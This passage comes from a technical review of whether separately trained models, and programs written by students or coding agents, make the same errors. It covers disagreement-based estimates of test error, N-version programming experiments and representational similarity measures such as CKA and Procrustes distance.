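Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using the theorem to estimate test error is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone who has the labels can compute the test error directly. They also argue that the theorem holds almost by definition. They call expected disagreement the model's predicted error, meaning the error rate it would have if the true labels followed its own probabilities, and calibration as Jiang and colleagues define it is strong enough to make predicted and actual error equal almost immediately. Kirsch and Gal replace the original proof with one of a few lines and show that CACE is at most 2, whereas Jiang and colleagues had allowed values up to the number of classes. A CACE above 1 still gives no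 information, because disagreement and test error both lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot differ by more than 1.

Jiang and colleagues accept the main point. They write in the final version of their paper that, without prior knowledge that calibration holds, checking it would require labelled test data, which would defeat the purpose of the method. According to Kirsch and Gal, Jiang's team added this caveat after reading a preprint of the objection. The team still thinks it may be possible to assume calibration when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

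Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration is stable enough for that. They trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and evaluated the ensemble on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs of the same ten classes from another collection. For each, they measured calibration on the inputs with the least disagreement, then gradually included inputs with more. Calibration worsened as they included these inputs, even on CIFAR-10, and was markedly worse overall on CINIC-10. They saw the same pattern on two other image data sets. The bound is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where a user would most want a reliable estimate.

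Shift could do this, for example, if all runs had learned to rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on X-rays of sick patients. On images from a scanner that leaves no such mark, the runs would all miss the disease, so disagreement and accuracy would both be low.

However, the same experiment shows that poor calibration doesn't always ruin the estimate. As Kirsch and Gal included more inputs, the gap between disagreement and test error levelled off, and test error grew almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. This can happen because calibration is sufficient for the two to be equal, but not necessary. CACE adds up the size of every deviation, whereas in the gap itself overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the regularity is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it. The objection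 therefore shows that the theorem cannot guarantee the estimate on unlabelled data, but only experiments with labels can settle whether disagreement tracks error in practice.

### When separate training runs must agree

The results so far are about inferring accuracy from agreement. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask instead when two separately trained models must agree. They study models that predict a number, such as a price or a probability, and measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions, $D(f_1,f_2) = \mathbb{E}[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2]$. A model is accurate if its mean squared error (MSE) against the true values is low.

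Their argument compares the two models with their average, $\bar{f} = (f_1+f_2)/2$, which nobody needs to build. If the models miss the true value by $r_1$ and $r_2$, their average misses it by $(r_1+r_2)/2$. Since $(r_1-r_2)^2 = 2r_1^2 + 2r_2^2 - (r_1+r_2)^2$, averaging over inputs gives

$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar{f})\big)$$

For example, if the true value is 10 and the models predict 12 and 16, their squared errors are 4 and 36, and the squared error of their average is 16. The formula gives 2 × (4 + 36 − 32) = 16, which is the squared difference between 12 and 16. So if averaging two models can't bring the squared error much below the mean of their individual squared errors, their predictions must be close.

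For neural networks, the average of two networks with $n$ internal units each is itself a network with $2n$ units: one places the two side by side and averages their outputs. The average therefore cannot beat the best network of size $2n$. Let $R(n)$ be the lowest error that any network with at most $n$ units can reach. If both models come within $\varepsilon$ of $R(n)$, then

$$D(f_1,f_2) \le 4\big(R(n) - R(2n) + \varepsilon\big)$$

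Two networks must agree closely if each is nearly the best of its size and doubling the size would hardly help, though their weights can still be completely different.

Such sizes always exist. If the true values lie between 0 and 1, some constant prediction has an error of at most 1, and error cannot fall below 0. Doubling the network's size can therefore lower the error by 0.1 at most ten times, so at some size below about 1,000 units, the next doubling must lower it by no more than 0.1. In practice, the gain from doubling usually shrinks as a power of size, $n^{-\gamma}$. Eaton and colleagues give a typical range of 0.05 to 0.5 for $\gamma$ in large networks. To halve the bound (ignoring $\varepsilon$), a network needs to be four times larger if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but about a million times larger if it is 0.05.

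Models can agree in this way without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues illustrate this with stacking, which draws ready-made models at random and fits the best weighted combination of them. Suppose one available model in a million is perfect and the rest are useless. Two people who each draw a thousand models will almost certainly both miss the perfect one. Drawing another thousand would hardly have improved either combination, so the two combinations must agree closely, even though both are poor. Because near-optimal training produces agreement whether or not the models are right, agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy.

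The result is more encouraging for predicting one model's faults from another's. Suppose two networks predict probabilities, the best error at their size is 0.100, the best at twice the size is 0.095, and each network is within 0.002 of the best at their size. Then $D$ is at most 4 × 0.007 = 0.028, so their predictions can differ by more than 0.5 on at most 0.028/0.25 ≈ 11% of inputs. On all the others, if one network is off by 0.9, the other is off by at least 0.4. This is hard to apply because engineers generally cannot tell how close a network is to the best of its size, although they can estimate the gain from doubling the size by training larger networks and testing them on labelled data. A small difference in predicted probability can also change the final answer if a prediction lies near the threshold between two classes.

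## Experiments that train the same network many times

Theory does not settle how strongly separately trained models share their errors. The cleanest way to measure this is to train the same network many times, changing one ingredient at a time. If two networks differ only in their random seed, their disagreement measures the effect of chance alone, and the errors they share come from the task, the data or the architecture. If they also learn from different samples of data, their disagreement includes the effect of the sample. Changing the architecture tests how much the errors depend on it.

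### Twenty-seven programs for one task

An early experiment of this kind varied the programmer instead of the random seed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because using one set for all of them could have filtered out mistakes they had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

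Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Combining programs from different universities did not help. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of those inputs too, although independence predicts less than one joint failure for this pair. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students had given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts they found most difficult.

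About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, but programs with the same fault didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of them failed on the same input because of it only eight times. Someone who had tested one of these programs would have known what kind of mistake to look for in the other three, but the failing inputs would have been nearly useless for finding it. Another mistake did make programs fail on the same inputs. At least two students checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the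 second fail.

### Pairs of networks that differ in one respect

Nakkiran and Bansal reported that disagreement between networks trained on separate samples matched their test error. The match also held for decision trees and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and for samples of different sizes. But their design saves no labels, because the second network needs its own labelled training set, which could instead be used to measure the first network's test error.

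Jiang and colleagues avoided this by training both networks on the same data. In their most detailed experiment, they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over 100 networks for each design:

| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
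| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the training data only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

With different training data, disagreement is slightly higher than test error. With shared data, it is about a tenth lower.

Some drop is to be expected, because a sample of training data has gaps that affect every network trained on it. If a sample happens to contain few white cats, most networks trained on it will have trouble with white cats, whatever their seed. To see the effect on disagreement, consider an input with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the share of seeds that get it wrong after training on a given sample. Two runs on that sample disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If each run has its own sample instead, only the average of $p$ over all samples matters. Call it $\bar{p}$. The runs then disagree with probability $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, and the difference between the two designs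 is

$$2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)] = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

Suppose that for half of the possible training samples, 10% of seeds produce a network that gets a given input wrong, and for the other half, 50% do. Two networks disagree on that input 42% of the time if their samples are drawn separately, but only 34% of the time if they share a sample. The error rate is 30% in both cases. Networks that share a sample are more often both wrong, and disagreement does not detect those errors.

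In practice, the drop is surprisingly small. New starting weights alone produce nearly as much disagreement as an entirely new sample. One reason may be that training amplifies tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the starting weights changes as many predictions as changing all the sources of randomness together. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated this result, although it depended on how long training lasted.

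To be useful for choosing between models, disagreement must also track differences in their test error. Jiang and colleagues varied the width of the networks, the learning rate and other settings, and compared disagreement with test error across the resulting pairs. $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, was generally above 0.85. But only some of the networks were trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as mirror images. Within either group, $R^2$ was only about 0.7. So disagreement is more useful for choosing between a network trained with augmentation and one trained without it than for choosing between two networks from the same group.

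Test error also approximately matched the disagreement rate for photographs of house numbers, for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for networks trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some of these networks got more than half of the test images wrong. When the two networks shared their training data, test error was typically within 30% of the disagreement rate. The gap was larger for simple networks trained on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits.

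### When the test images change style

Jiang and colleagues also tested their networks on images unlike the ones they had trained on. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Pairs of larger networks trained on one style and then classified images in all four. The networks in a pair shared their training data and had already been through pre-training, which here meant training on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The results for six of the combinations were as follows:

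| Training style | Test style | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Photographs | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Cartoons | Art | 0.256 | 0.253 |
| Sketches | Art | 0.519 | 0.414 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 0.672 | 0.210 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 0.718 | 0.250 |

Jiang and colleagues count the last three rows as failures and consider the equality approximately satisfied everywhere else. This is generous, since the estimate for networks trained on sketches and tested on art is off by ten percentage points. Disagreement also tends to underestimate test error, which is the more dangerous mistake. It was lower than test error in eleven of the twelve combinations in which the style changed, and slightly higher whenever the style stayed the same.

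The networks trained on photographs often give the same wrong answer on cartoons. By the accounting identity, two networks with error rate $e$ must give the same wrong answer on at least $e - \text{Dis}$ of the inputs, because the fraction that both get wrong cannot exceed $e$. For cartoons, this minimum is 0.672 − 0.210, or 46% of all images. Ranking the test styles by disagreement also gives the wrong order. Networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons disagree less than those trained on cartoons and tested on art, although their error rate is more than two and a half times as high.

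This is, however, a good case for predicting one network's errors from another's. The same identity implies that at least 84% of the errors one of these networks makes on cartoons are also made by the other, so a tester who had labelled the first network's errors would already know most of the second's.

Jiang and colleagues found that pre-training often brought the disagreement rate closer to the error rate, even though it gives both networks the same starting point. Without pre-training, networks trained on cartoons got 69% of the art images wrong and disagreed on 42%, while the two rates were nearly equal for pre-trained networks.

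### Does one error make another more likely?

Jordan asked whether some training runs produce better networks than others, or only score higher by chance on a particular test set. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with identical settings. The runs averaged 94.4% accuracy, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of such images, compared with about 0.15 points on the actual test set.

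Errors on different images were also nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. In the entire test set, Jordan found only five pairs of images that deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. The result applies to fully trained networks, though. When he stopped training early, some runs were consistently better than others.

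Because errors on different images are nearly independent, we can predict how much test scores will vary between runs. Madani and colleagues showed that, with two classes, the variance of the error on an image is half the rate at which two runs disagree on it. If errors are independent across $n$ images, the test score therefore has a variance of $\text{Dis}/2n$, where $\text{Dis}$ is the average disagreement rate. If the ensemble is also calibrated, disagreement equals the average error rate $\bar{e}$, so the variance is $\bar{e}/2n$. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images implies a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and its predictions matched the measured variation with an $R^2$ of 0.996.

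Errors can be nearly independent even though separate runs often fail together, because Jordan compares two images within the same run, while a shared error involves two runs and a single image. Once we know how often runs fail on a blurred frog and on a blurred truck, knowing that a network got the frog wrong barely helps predict whether it will get the truck wrong. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, hard images produce many shared errors even if every run's errors are independent coin flips with a different bias for each image.

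If Jordan's result held exactly, all runs of the same training procedure would also be about equally similar. Any two would share errors at the rate that Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives for the average pair, apart from small random differences. Choosing the most similar run as a reference model would then be no better than choosing any other run.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 ResNet18 networks, each on its own random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each network, they extracted the 50 main directions along which its last layer's activations varied, and treated these as the features it had learned. They counted features from two networks as the same if their values correlated strongly across the test images. The more features two networks shared, the higher the minimum rate at which they made the same mistakes.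 Pairs with few shared features varied widely in how often they made the same mistakes, so having few features in common did not guarantee different errors.

The two findings are compatible if similarity varies only a little between runs. A feature that two networks share might slightly raise their chance of both failing on each of thousands of images, without producing a large correlation between any two images. Jordan's measurements are consistent with a small effect of this kind, since test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, slightly above the 0.145 that full independence predicts. The 20 networks also differed in their training data, whereas Jordan's differed only in their seed. Jiang, Baek and Kolter found a stronger effect when they compared more than 20 different architectures. Jordan's result does not cover that case, because an image that is hard for one architecture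 may be easy for another. Measuring similarity is therefore more likely to help in choosing a reference model among different architectures than among different seeds.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter's work on these features also led them to ordinary data on which disagreement is a poor estimate of error. They had observed that networks mostly learn the features that occur often, and that runs tend to give different answers on images with many rare features. They reasoned that merging classes should not upset the match between disagreement and error, but that changing the mix of common and rare features could. To test this, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were, divided them into five equal groups, and trained and tested new networks within each group. In the middle group, the networks were wrong on 41% of the images but disagreed on only 31%. On the full data set the figures were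 19% and 15%, and they stayed about equally close when classes were merged. In two of the five groups, disagreement matched error no worse than on the full data. The result still weakens the argument that calibration can be assumed whenever training and test data come from the same distribution.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Runs can also perform almost identically on data like their training data and then diverge on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection used for training, all 100 runs were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. On average, two runs gave the same answer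 on 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 66% of the pairs, and all were wrong on 5%.

Even here, disagreement would have been a bad estimate of test error. The runs disagreed on 6.9% of the pairs but were wrong on about 16%, so two typical runs must have given the same wrong answer on at least 9%. Some of these shared errors may be due to the labels, since McCoy and colleagues think that some of the pairs every run got wrong are mislabelled.

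They then tested the same runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. It fails when subject and object trade places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. Nearly all the divergence was in the main HANS category that contains these swaps, and the runs were reasonably consistent on the other five.

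McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit the training data equally well. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the runs that used grammar and the runs that relied on the shortcut ended in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. Comparing weights could therefore separate the two groups even though comparing MNLI scores could not.

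This result shows the risk of using one model's test results for another. One run handles swapped sentences fairly well and another gets them all wrong, although both have the same architecture, data, pre-training and accuracy on the ordinary test set. Comparing their predictions on unlabelled swapped sentences could have revealed the problem, because two runs with accuracies of 0% and 66% must disagree on at least 66% of them. The same comparison would give no warning for the networks trained on photographs, which fail on cartoons together and disagree little.

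In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other kinds of data. They found examples in medical imaging, computer vision and language processing.

Some shifts divide runs less sharply than HANS does. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. The standard deviation on sketches is more than seven times as large, but two runs would still rarely differ by more than one point. HANS was built to separate a specific shortcut from real use of grammar, so it can reveal differences that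 an average over a broad set of images would hide.

### Programs written by current language models

BERT is tiny by current standards, and training one of today's large language models a hundred times would be extremely expensive. Having existing models write many programs for the same task is much cheaper. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) did this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the missile interceptor specification from 1986. They ran 23 models in five coding agents (systems that let a model write and run code by itself) and had each model write one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

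More than half of these programs, 27, never failed. The others had 429 joint failures, far more than the 115 expected if they had failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, but that doesn't show that the agents' failures were less dependent, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about three quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures, where independence predicts fewer than three.

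Most of the overlap is due to a single mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. The number of matching pairs that Ron and colleagues report implies that, of the 21 programs that ever failed, 16 failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs of failing programs had identical failures somewhat less often when they came from different agents (55%) than when they came from the same agent (65%). For these programs, knowing one program's failures would often have meant knowing all of another's, even across programming languages and companies.

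A single specification may be unusual in having one such trap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered 224 programming problems with twelve language models, five programming languages and three ways of phrasing the request. They too found that programs failed the same tests much more often than they would if their failures were independent. To measure the practical effect, they let several programs vote on each output and counted a problem as solved only if the majority passed every test. Five programs solved 91% of the problems, compared with 88% for a single program. This gain was less than half of what independent failures would have brought, and less than 30% when the programs came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the phrasing.

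Part of this overlap may be due to the difficulty of the tests rather than similarity between the models. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but tests within each group can still differ in difficulty. They also inspected the code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same fault, as with the students who compared cosines. Counting shared failures can therefore understate how many types of fault two programs have in common.

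## Whether similar internal representations mean similar behaviour

Similar activations do not guarantee that two networks will make the same mistakes on untested kinds of data, even though activations contain more information than final answers do. Two networks can have almost identical activations but give the same answer no more often than chance. They can also give identical answers with almost unrelated activations.

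### How the link can fail

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the simplest networks with a hidden layer, where the hidden activations are $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the activations from $h$ to $Qh$ but leaves the output the same, because the two changes cancel. A hidden layer can also contain activity that doesn't affect the output.

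Activity that doesn't affect the output can make two networks look very different even when they behave identically. Suppose each input has three independent features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with mean zero and equal variance, and the correct output is $x_1$. Network A has two hidden neurons with activations $(x_1, 10x_2)$, and network B has $(x_1, 10x_3)$. Both networks output the value of the first neuron and don't use the second, so they give the same output on every input and generalise identically. But the large unused activations dominate the comparison. CKA is 0.0001, PWCCA is 0.09, and the squared Procrustes distance between the scaled point clouds is 1.98 out of a possible 2.

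Conversely, networks with similar representations can behave differently if a neuron with small activations determines the answer. Suppose network C has activations $(10x_2, x_1)$ and network D has $(10x_2, x_3)$. Each answers "yes" if its second neuron is positive and "no" otherwise. If positive and negative values are equally common, the two networks agree on only half of the inputs, as expected by chance. Yet CKA is 0.9999, PWCCA is 0.91 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02.

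The scores can even be perfect. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_3$ always coincide in the data used for the comparison, as a cow's shape and the grass under it might in a set of photographs. C and D then have identical activations and give identical answers. On new data where the two features vary independently, C and D agree half the time. Comparing activations on the original data could not have predicted this.

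Nonlinear networks can also behave the same while their internal representations differ. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it so that its activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it predicted for any training image. A survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers set the CKA scores between several layers to values chosen in advance while hardly changing the models' behaviour.

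In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. This appears to contradict the point above, but they use "functional similarity" in a weaker sense, to mean that the same information about the task can be read from both layers. They measure it by stitching, which means training a small layer to translate one network's activations into the other's and letting the rest of the second network produce the answer. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, the stitched network almost always kept at least 95% of the second network's accuracy when representational similarity was close to 1. Many pairs with low similarity also reached that level.

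Two networks that differ only in their final layer would pass the similarity test, however different their answers are. The guarantee also applies only to perfect similarity. Almudévar and Ortega's score is the share of the variance in one layer that the best translation from the other can reproduce. Networks C and D score 0.99, but the 1% of the variance that the translation misses contains everything that determines the answer.

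Ordinary training may rarely produce networks like A and B. Braun and colleagues show that small random errors in the weights do more damage when the hidden activations and the output weights are large. In network A, for example, the ignored neuron's output weight should be exactly zero, and a small error in it changes the output ten times as much as the same error in the useful neuron's weight. In the linear networks that withstand such errors best, the training data completely determine which inputs the hidden layer represents as alike. Requiring good generalisation or robustness to noisy inputs does not have this effect. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore make activations more comparable, but Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of training that one cannot take for granted. Experiments are needed to test whether the bias is strong enough in practice.

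### The first systematic test

Ding and colleagues proposed a simple way to test a similarity measure. They collect many representations and use the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For each of the others, they use the measure to compute its distance from the reference, and they also compute the difference in accuracy. The measure succeeds if distance and accuracy difference put the representations in the same order, which gives a rank correlation of 1. If the two are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.

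The collections included 10 BERT models with different pre-training seeds, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, 100 smaller BERT models and 100 image classifiers. For the pre-trained models, accuracy meant the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations. For the others, it meant the model's own accuracy on shifted data. The main results were:

| What varies | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
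|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer (BERT) | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pre-training seed and amount of activity deleted (BERT) | Probe: is a film review positive? | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | HANS, main category | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds (smaller BERT) | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
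| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds (smaller BERT) | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (image classifiers) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained model further for a particular task. Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, although CKA and PWCCA each did slightly better on some tests.

The second row shows a weakness of CKA. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from a layer's activations, starting with those along which the activations vary least. For BERT's last layer, they had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger change than a new random seed causes. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, which is also why it rates networks C and D as nearly identical. PWCCA has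 the opposite weakness. It rated the seventh layer of a BERT model as more similar to any other layer of the same model than to the seventh layer of a BERT model with a different seed.

The high correlations in the first two rows are weak evidence about whether similar models make similar mistakes, because they come from comparing different layers or damaged copies of layers. Someone looking for a reference model would compare the same layer in several intact models. The HANS result is encouraging and closer to that situation. Ding and colleagues computed the activations on ordinary sentence pairs, yet distance from the reference partly predicted the difference in accuracy on HANS.

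Choosing the most accurate model as the reference requires testing all of them. Ding and colleagues explain that a poor model may be far from the good models and even further from other poor models that make different mistakes. Distance from a poor model would therefore be a worse guide to accuracy. A user who has tested only one model can't tell whether it is one of the good ones.

The measures hardly work in the last three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on these tests may vary too little between models, or that varying both seeds makes the comparison harder. They published these cases as a challenge for new measures.

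Khandaita and Gerken (2026) took up the language part of the challenge in *From Layers to Networks*. Their measure, AD-CKA, combines several layers of each network before comparing the networks. For each layer, it turns the table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk from one input to another. It then multiplies the layers' tables together, which strengthens links that the layers share, and uses CKA to compare the two networks' products. The correlation rose to 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, clearly better than with the older measures, but most of the differences in accuracy remain unexplained.

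### Twenty-four measures compared

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. The datasets cover language, images and graphs such as citation networks. Two of its six tests compare activations with behaviour. For each dataset and architecture, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed and computed the similarity of all 45 pairs. A measure does well on the first test if less similar pairs differ more in accuracy, and on the second if they differ more in their individual outputs.

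The other four tests use models or layers that are set up so that they should differ. Three of them compare groups of models trained on partly random labels, on data with an artificial clue to the label, or with different amounts of augmentation. A measure does well if it gives higher similarity scores to models within a group than to models from different groups. In the last test, nearby layers of a network should be more similar than distant ones.

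No measure did well everywhere. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which is little used. It measures how much an input's nearest neighbours in one network's activations overlap with its nearest neighbours in the other's. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance was in the top half for all three kinds of data.

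These overall ranks hide how weak the link to behaviour often was. The following correlations are for one architecture and dataset of each kind:

| Measure | Accuracy: graph | Accuracy: language | Accuracy: image | Outputs: graph | Outputs: language | Outputs: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
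| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

With so few pairs, correlations below about 0.3 are not statistically significant. Because there are 24 measures, some will also rank highly by chance.

Most of the measures in the table track differences in outputs better than differences in accuracy. This makes sense, since models with equal accuracy can fail on different inputs. If seeds differ as little in true accuracy as they did in Jordan's experiments, a measure also has little difference in accuracy to detect. Neither test in ReSi directly measures whether models make the same errors.

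The test with artificial clues is relevant to fault types because models that rely on the same clue should fail when it is missing or misleading. For the image classifiers in the same selection, CKA and Procrustes distance separated the groups perfectly. For BERT, no measure scored above 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. So comparing activations can reveal a shared shortcut in some networks, but the same measure may not find one in others.

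Khandaita and Gerken tested their measures on ReSi too, including on SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. A variant of their multi-layer method reached a correlation of 0.74 with differences in outputs, compared with 0.57 for the best of the 24 older measures. The deepest layers worked best in the tests on outputs, but layers spread across the network worked best in those on accuracy. For ResNet101, a large image classifier, no measure, old or new, had a correlation above 0.18 with differences in accuracy.

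### Models that differ more widely

Representational and behavioural similarity correlate more strongly when the models are more varied. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. It trained a new linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' answers in nine ways. Several of these, including error consistency, depend on which images the models get right and wrong, so the study comes closer than ReSi to measuring shared errors. The average correlations were 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA and 0.53 for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. The average was 0.30 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's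 activations from the other's, and 0.22 for canonical correlation analysis, the method on which PWCCA is based.

These figures probably overstate how well the measures would work for choosing a reference model. The pool included untrained copies of four architectures, which behave very differently from trained models. Procrustes distance, CKA and RSA were also the best measures at separating trained from untrained models, so part of their success may come from this easy distinction. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer differences, such as those between random seeds. They also trained new classifiers on the activations, so their results concern what can be read from a layer rather than the original models' outputs.

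Most of the behavioural measures barely separated convolutional networks from transformers, so models with very different architectures can behave alike when they classify images. A representational measure that mainly detects architecture would therefore predict their mistakes poorly. The soft-matching distance, which pairs up individual neurons, distinguished architectures best of all the measures.

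### Whether similarity carries over to other data

Predicting behaviour on new data also requires knowing whether two models with similar representations on one dataset have similar representations on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. The scores varied between datasets, particularly for moderately similar pairs, but the pairs' relative order was more stable. The correlation between the pairs' scores on two datasets averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

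The stability of the order depended mainly on the training objective, the task that a model learns from. The order was most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of the same picture. Supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images, were the least consistent, especially when compared with models trained to match images with captions. Architecture mattered little, and model size mattered less than the objective. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so they carry over less well to images outside those categories. They can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data, because the two largely go together. For example, only image–text models had learned from the very largest datasets.

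This is a problem for using reference models, since most of the classifiers in the experiments on shared errors are supervised. The order was also least stable for unusual images. Similarities on two medical datasets and a set of aircraft photographs were only weakly related to similarities on most other data. A user who picks a reference model for a medical classifier by comparing activations on everyday photographs could easily pick the wrong one. Comparing activations on unlabelled medical images would be safer.

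Similarity may predict little about behaviour even when both are measured on the same dataset. On sets of closely related classes, such as species of flowers, pairs of models with low CKA tended to differ more in accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar activations. Ciernik and colleagues think varied photographs offer more ways to reach the right answer, such as using the background. If so, similarity is least informative about accuracy on the broad datasets that researchers most often use to compare models.

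### Comparing one model's circuits across kinds of data

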